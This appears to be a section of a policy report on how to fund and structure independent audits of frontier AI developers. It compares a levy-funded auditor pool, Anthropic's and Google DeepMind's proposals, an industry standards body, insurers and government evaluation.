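Developers could fund a verification pool far more easily than a $2 billion insurance policy, because even the deepest audits would cost a tiny fraction of what developers spend on data centres. No such pool exists for AI yet. The most detailed design comes from two researchers at non-profit groups. Anthropic has suggested a pool as an optional addition to a broader law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body that would certify auditors.

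### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each frontier developer pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, mostly chips and data centres, into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the auditors, so a developer could not hire a lenient auditor or drop a strict one.

An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would admit only auditors with good security and a record of finding weaknesses in models, and it would approve their methods. Auditors would have to change clients after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. If membership were voluntary, though, the heaviest sanction would be expulsion, which a company that disliked its auditor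 might welcome.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, to provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. That fund mixes company and philanthropic money, and an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The fund shows that rival developers can contribute to a pool that someone else manages. However, an audit might threaten a donor's next launch, which the fund's research grants rarely do.

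Neither author works for a developer. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Tlaie was at SaferAI, which rates developers' safety frameworks and might itself want work from the fund. Their plan leaves open who would sit on the non-profit's board, so it is unclear whether the board would tend to drop strict auditors.

### Anthropic's optional fund

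Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June and aimed mainly at the US government, would let developers choose their evaluators, with a pool only as a possible addition. Each large developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of the risk. The evaluator could generally publish anything that didn't reveal confidential information, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

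A government could then add safeguards such as cooling-off periods or a common industry fund. To discourage auditor shopping, an agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, "particularly in high-stakes cases".

Much would depend on who decides that the stakes are high. If the developer's own tests triggered random assignment, a developer that reported a low risk could keep choosing its own evaluator. An outside trigger, such as the computing power used in training, would be harder to avoid. The ratings could also reward evaluators that reason impressively in public about tests they ran badly. Ratings based partly on back-checks would be more informative.

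Anthropic would pay for and undergo these audits, so it has an interest in rules it finds acceptable, and perhaps in making rivals meet standards it already meets. Even so, one of its options is stricter than anything in the Illinois law. If an evaluator had too little time or access, an agency could stop the developer from deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem.

OpenAI's position is closer to current practice, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would hire their own auditors, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, would set the audit methods but not the level of safety a model must reach. Fathom campaigns for licensed IVOs, so its account of a competing plan may not be entirely charitable.

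### Standards bodies that developers would pay for

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a broader institution that would test models itself. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* bases the institution on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Outside auditors would help with the assessments.

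Several rivals, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, praised the idea. The Trump administration was already considering something similar. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, although it was unclear who would fund it.

FINRA's record is a reason for caution. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA labelled no brokers as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk brokers. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, thought at least 13 deserved the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than following the rules. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for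 starting with a voluntary system, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear timetable for making the system compulsory.

The White House plan stalled, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working on their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the collaboration on 15 September, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch the body, known as SAFA, by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are still undecided.

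SAFA could influence auditors even if each developer kept paying its own auditor. An auditor that lost its certificate might lose every client at once, much as it would if the only pool dropped it. 李's Chinese account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says that the working group has discussed METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, though it had not approached everyone on its list. Barnes would bring rare expertise, but METR's head would then be advising the body that decides which auditors qualify, and three of the developers METR evaluates would be running that body.

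To limit this influence, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but using money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the companies' offer of common standards only if governments and civil society help write them.

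### What a levy would raise

Koivula and Tlaie estimated that leading developers' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, and that each would therefore pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. The table below shows the two ends of that range, with three invented developers between them.

| Developer | AI capital spending | Levy at 0.05% | Share of the pool | Share if A leaves |
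|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100bn | $50m | 33% | – |
| B | $80bn | $40m | 27% | 40% |
| C | $60bn | $30m | 20% | 30% |
| D | $40bn | $20m | 13% | 20% |
| E | $19bn | $9.5m | 6% | 10% |
| Total | $299bn | $149.5m | | $99.5m remains |

These spending figures date from 2025, and the industry has spent more since. If all five developers had doubled their spending by 2026, the same rate would raise about $299 million, and each developer's share of the total would be unchanged.

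Even the smaller sum is more than the audits should need. Brundage and colleagues put the deepest kind of audit at several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, five audits would cost $25 million, which a levy of 0.01 per cent would cover. The rest of the $149.5 million could pay for back-checks, research on better tests and training new auditors. Brundage and colleagues also think that even a small levy could greatly expand the field.

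Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy. A developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending, while the cloud company it rents from has a great deal and may not build frontier models. Developers would also have to decide which of their data centres serve general-purpose AI. If A could classify half of its $100 billion as ordinary cloud computing, it would save $25 million a year. A levy on all spending on computing for frontier models, whether rented or owned, would be fairer, but someone would have to check the accounts.

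### When the largest member leaves

Suppose A's auditor finds a serious fault and A threatens to leave. In a voluntary pool, A's departure would cut income from $149.5 million to $99.5 million. To replace the lost money, the pool would have to raise its rate from 0.05 to about 0.075 per cent, and B's bill would rise from $40 million to $60 million. B would then supply 40 per cent of the pool's income, a larger share than A did, so a threat by B to leave would be harder to resist.

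A pool could reduce the financial pressure by setting a lower rate or building a reserve. At 0.01 per cent, A's exit would leave $19.9 million, just short of the $20 million needed for the other four audits at $5 million each. A reserve equal to one year's income at the full rate would replace A's $50 million a year for about three years. But a reserve can't make A show its next model to an auditor. Losing the audit of what may be the most capable model would matter much more to the public than losing a third of the pool's income, and the pool's managers might soften a finding to keep A in the pool.

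Under a compulsory levy, A would still owe its $50 million and have to submit to an audit, but it could press politicians to lower the rate. Halving the rate would cost the pool about $75 million a year, more than it would lose if A left a voluntary pool. The cuts to the PCAOB's budget show that this is a realistic danger. A law that fixed the rate for five or ten years would give the auditors some protection, as would a lower rate that developers had less reason to fight.

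The levy alone would be too small to make a developer leave. A's levy of $50 million would be one two-thousandth of its capital spending, and a delay of a few weeks to a major model could easily cost it more. A developer would therefore be most likely to leave a voluntary pool when an auditor had found something important.

### Few auditors and restricted access

More money would not immediately produce more qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues counted roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. If the whole field had 300 specialists, the $149.5 million fund could spend almost $500,000 on each, perhaps enough to attract some engineers from AI developers.

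Random assignment is also less effective when few auditors qualify. A developer's chance of drawing the most lenient auditor is one in four if there are four auditors, and one in two if there are only two. A developer that knows which auditors are strict could improve its odds by hiring one of them for unrelated work, then objecting that the auditor has a conflict of interest. A pool would therefore have to forbid its auditors from accepting other work from any developer they might later audit.

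Developers also decide what outside evaluators can see. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with an unreleased model, and often get only days. Most can only send it questions and read its answers, without access to its internal workings or training data. Because their access to the next model depends on a good relationship with the developer, they may feel pressure to avoid findings that would embarrass it. A pool that paid the auditor but still let the developer decide on access would not remove that pressure.

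In Gujarat, the plants had to admit the auditors the researchers assigned. An AI pool would need a similar legal right of access to models, records and staff. The FRONTIER Act would give its auditors such a right, and Anthropic's option of blocking new deployments would punish a developer that gave an evaluator too little time. California may go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state unveiled proposals in November for independent monitors at AI labs, whose continuing presence could make it harder to restrict what outsiders see.

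### Verdicts that are hard to repeat

To back-check a test on a frontier model, a second team may need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and the same version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in a report on third-party assessments that these are often difficult to get. A model can also give different answers to the same question.

A pool could ease most of these problems through contracts that require developers to store the version tested and auditors to hand over their prompts, settings and scores. The second team could then repeat each test several times and look for differences too large to be due to chance. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That would make good use of a small budget, but an auditor could then misreport results that looked ordinary, so some checks should be random.

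For judgements of adequacy, which nobody can check in this way, the pool could pay two auditors to reach separate conclusions. If each had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing inadequate safeguards, and their errors were independent, both would pass them only 4 per cent of the time. Requiring two passes would also delay more safe models. If each auditor had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly failing adequate safeguards, at least one would fail them 19 per cent of the time. The errors would probably not be independent in such a small field, because the auditors may have trained together or worked for the same developers.

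### Antitrust law and smaller entrants

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a pool would give the largest AI developers a regular reason to meet. They could use the pool to hold down auditors' fees or jointly refuse to work with a strict auditor. Hassabis would also let the new standards body coordinate a slowdown in development. That might be valuable in an emergency, but antitrust authorities look for agreements among rivals to delay their products.

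Koivula and Tlaie expect an independent administrator to reduce this risk. It would probably help if the administrator alone chose auditors, set their fees and saw each company's confidential information, though less so if the developers controlled the administrator's board. A law creating the pool could state what competitors may discuss and put an official in charge of anything else. SAFA, as planned, would lack that protection because the government would not oversee it.

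The levy itself would be small for newcomers. A startup with $200 million of capital spending would owe $100,000, a third of the lowest estimate for a basic audit, so larger members would subsidise its audit. Meeting the pool's standards could cost it much more. A requirement for a large security team might be routine for Google and unaffordable for a company of 30 people. Incumbents on the board might sincerely believe in such a rule and also benefit from it.

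Most of the proposals therefore exempt smaller developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Hassabis would exempt every model that scored below the frontier on a set of benchmarks. SAFA is not expected to assess Meta or most open-source developers at first. The Chinese account reports concern that SAFA could still become a barrier to them if it set standards without involving them.

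An exemption based on size can miss a dangerous model, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability tends to fall. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests adding a threshold based on what a model can do. Applying that threshold would require testing small developers' models, and a pool could pay for the tests so that startups didn't have to.

### The case for letting developers choose

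The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies under audit, argues that developers should engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This partly defends its members' control, but the argument is a good one. A developer knows which of its models has come close to a dangerous threshold and which kind of expert could assess it. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Apollo in deception, and a simple lottery could assign each to an audit that needs the other. A developer that sincerely wants to find faults would also hire the best auditor available, and a lottery might replace that auditor with a worse one.

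Letting developers choose their auditor can also save time. An auditor that knows a developer's systems can start work as soon as a model is ready, while a new one may spend its first weeks arranging secure access. If a rival is about to release a competing model, that delay could be expensive, and the developer might respond by giving the auditor less time for testing.

Confidentiality may be the developers' most serious concern, because every additional auditor that sees a model's weights or its most dangerous outputs could leak them. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a single body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Separate contracts spread that risk, but they leave several small auditors to defend against the same spies.

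A pool can address much of this without letting developers go back to choosing their auditors. It could pick auditors at random from those with the right specialism, assign them a year before they are needed, and keep the most sensitive work on the developer's premises. Two- or three-year terms would give auditors time to learn. Developers could also hire any other experts they liked, as long as the pool's auditor gave the official verdict.

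A compromise that let developers reject some candidates would need a large enough pool. If auditors were assigned at random and one of four was lenient, a developer could raise its chance of getting the lenient one from 25 to 33 per cent by vetoing one of the others. With only two auditors, a single veto would let the developer choose its auditor. Even Fathom, which wants verifiers to compete for clients, accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risks.

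The argument from expertise is therefore strongest now, while each specialty has only a few qualified auditors. It will weaken if training funded by the levy produces more of them.

### How the arrangements compare

A government could also skip private auditors and test the models itself. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo combined, and £66 million a year, so it does not depend on developers' fees. Anthropic suggests that government evaluation might one day replace private evaluators altogether.

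Its American counterpart is weaker. Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he had once worked at Anthropic. Government tests can also be too strict, or at least unpredictable. In June, Anthropic temporarily disabled two models after the government imposed export controls, which it called excessive for the problems officials had found. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

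Insurers are more independent of politicians and can refuse to cover a developer that withholds information. Fortune (2026) reports that they may eventually require audits before insuring leading AI companies. This requirement would help most with ordinary losses, since an insurer has little at stake beyond its policy limit.

The table compares the arrangements by the ways a developer might capture its auditor. In the compulsory pool, shown in the third column, a public body assigns the auditors.

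| Channel | Developer-pays | Voluntary pool | Compulsory pool | Insurer-verifier | Government evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Developer can shop | Pool assigns, but a developer can leave | Closed to the developer | Developer can shop for an insurer | Closed to the developer |
| Payment | Next contract depends on the client | Large members can threaten to leave | Politicians or lobbyists can cut the rate | Premiums reward leniency; claims punish it | Politicians can cut the budget |
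| Sale of other services | Open unless the law forbids it | Pool can forbid it | Law can forbid it | Insurer is also selling cover | Mostly closed |
| Shares and future jobs | Open | Open without separate rules | Open without separate rules | Open without separate rules | Shares easier to ban; future jobs still tempting |
| Access and information | Developer decides | Developer mostly decides | Auditor's right, if the law grants one | Insurer can refuse cover | Voluntary unless the law compels it |
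| The standard | Often the developer's own | Members may write it | Public body can write it, under lobbying | Insurer writes it, mainly for insured losses | Government writes it, under lobbying |
| Shared outlook | Strong | Strong | Strong, though rotation may help | Weaker if insurers train their own staff | Somewhat weaker |

The compulsory pool closes the most channels through which an individual developer could capture its auditors, but only if the law also gives those auditors access and keeps the industry from controlling the board. A voluntary pool with the same auditors would be quicker to set up, but developers could avoid it much more easily. Neither pool would do much to prevent capture through the prospect of future jobs or a shared outlook, because both would recruit from the same few hundred people.

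Government evaluators could do the pool's back-checks instead of replacing its auditors, since the pool's board could not dismiss the evaluators. An institute with 100 staff could repeat a sample of the tests done on five developers' models more easily than it could conduct five full audits. The United States would first have to give CAISI the staff and a legal right to test the models, since developers now give it access voluntarily.
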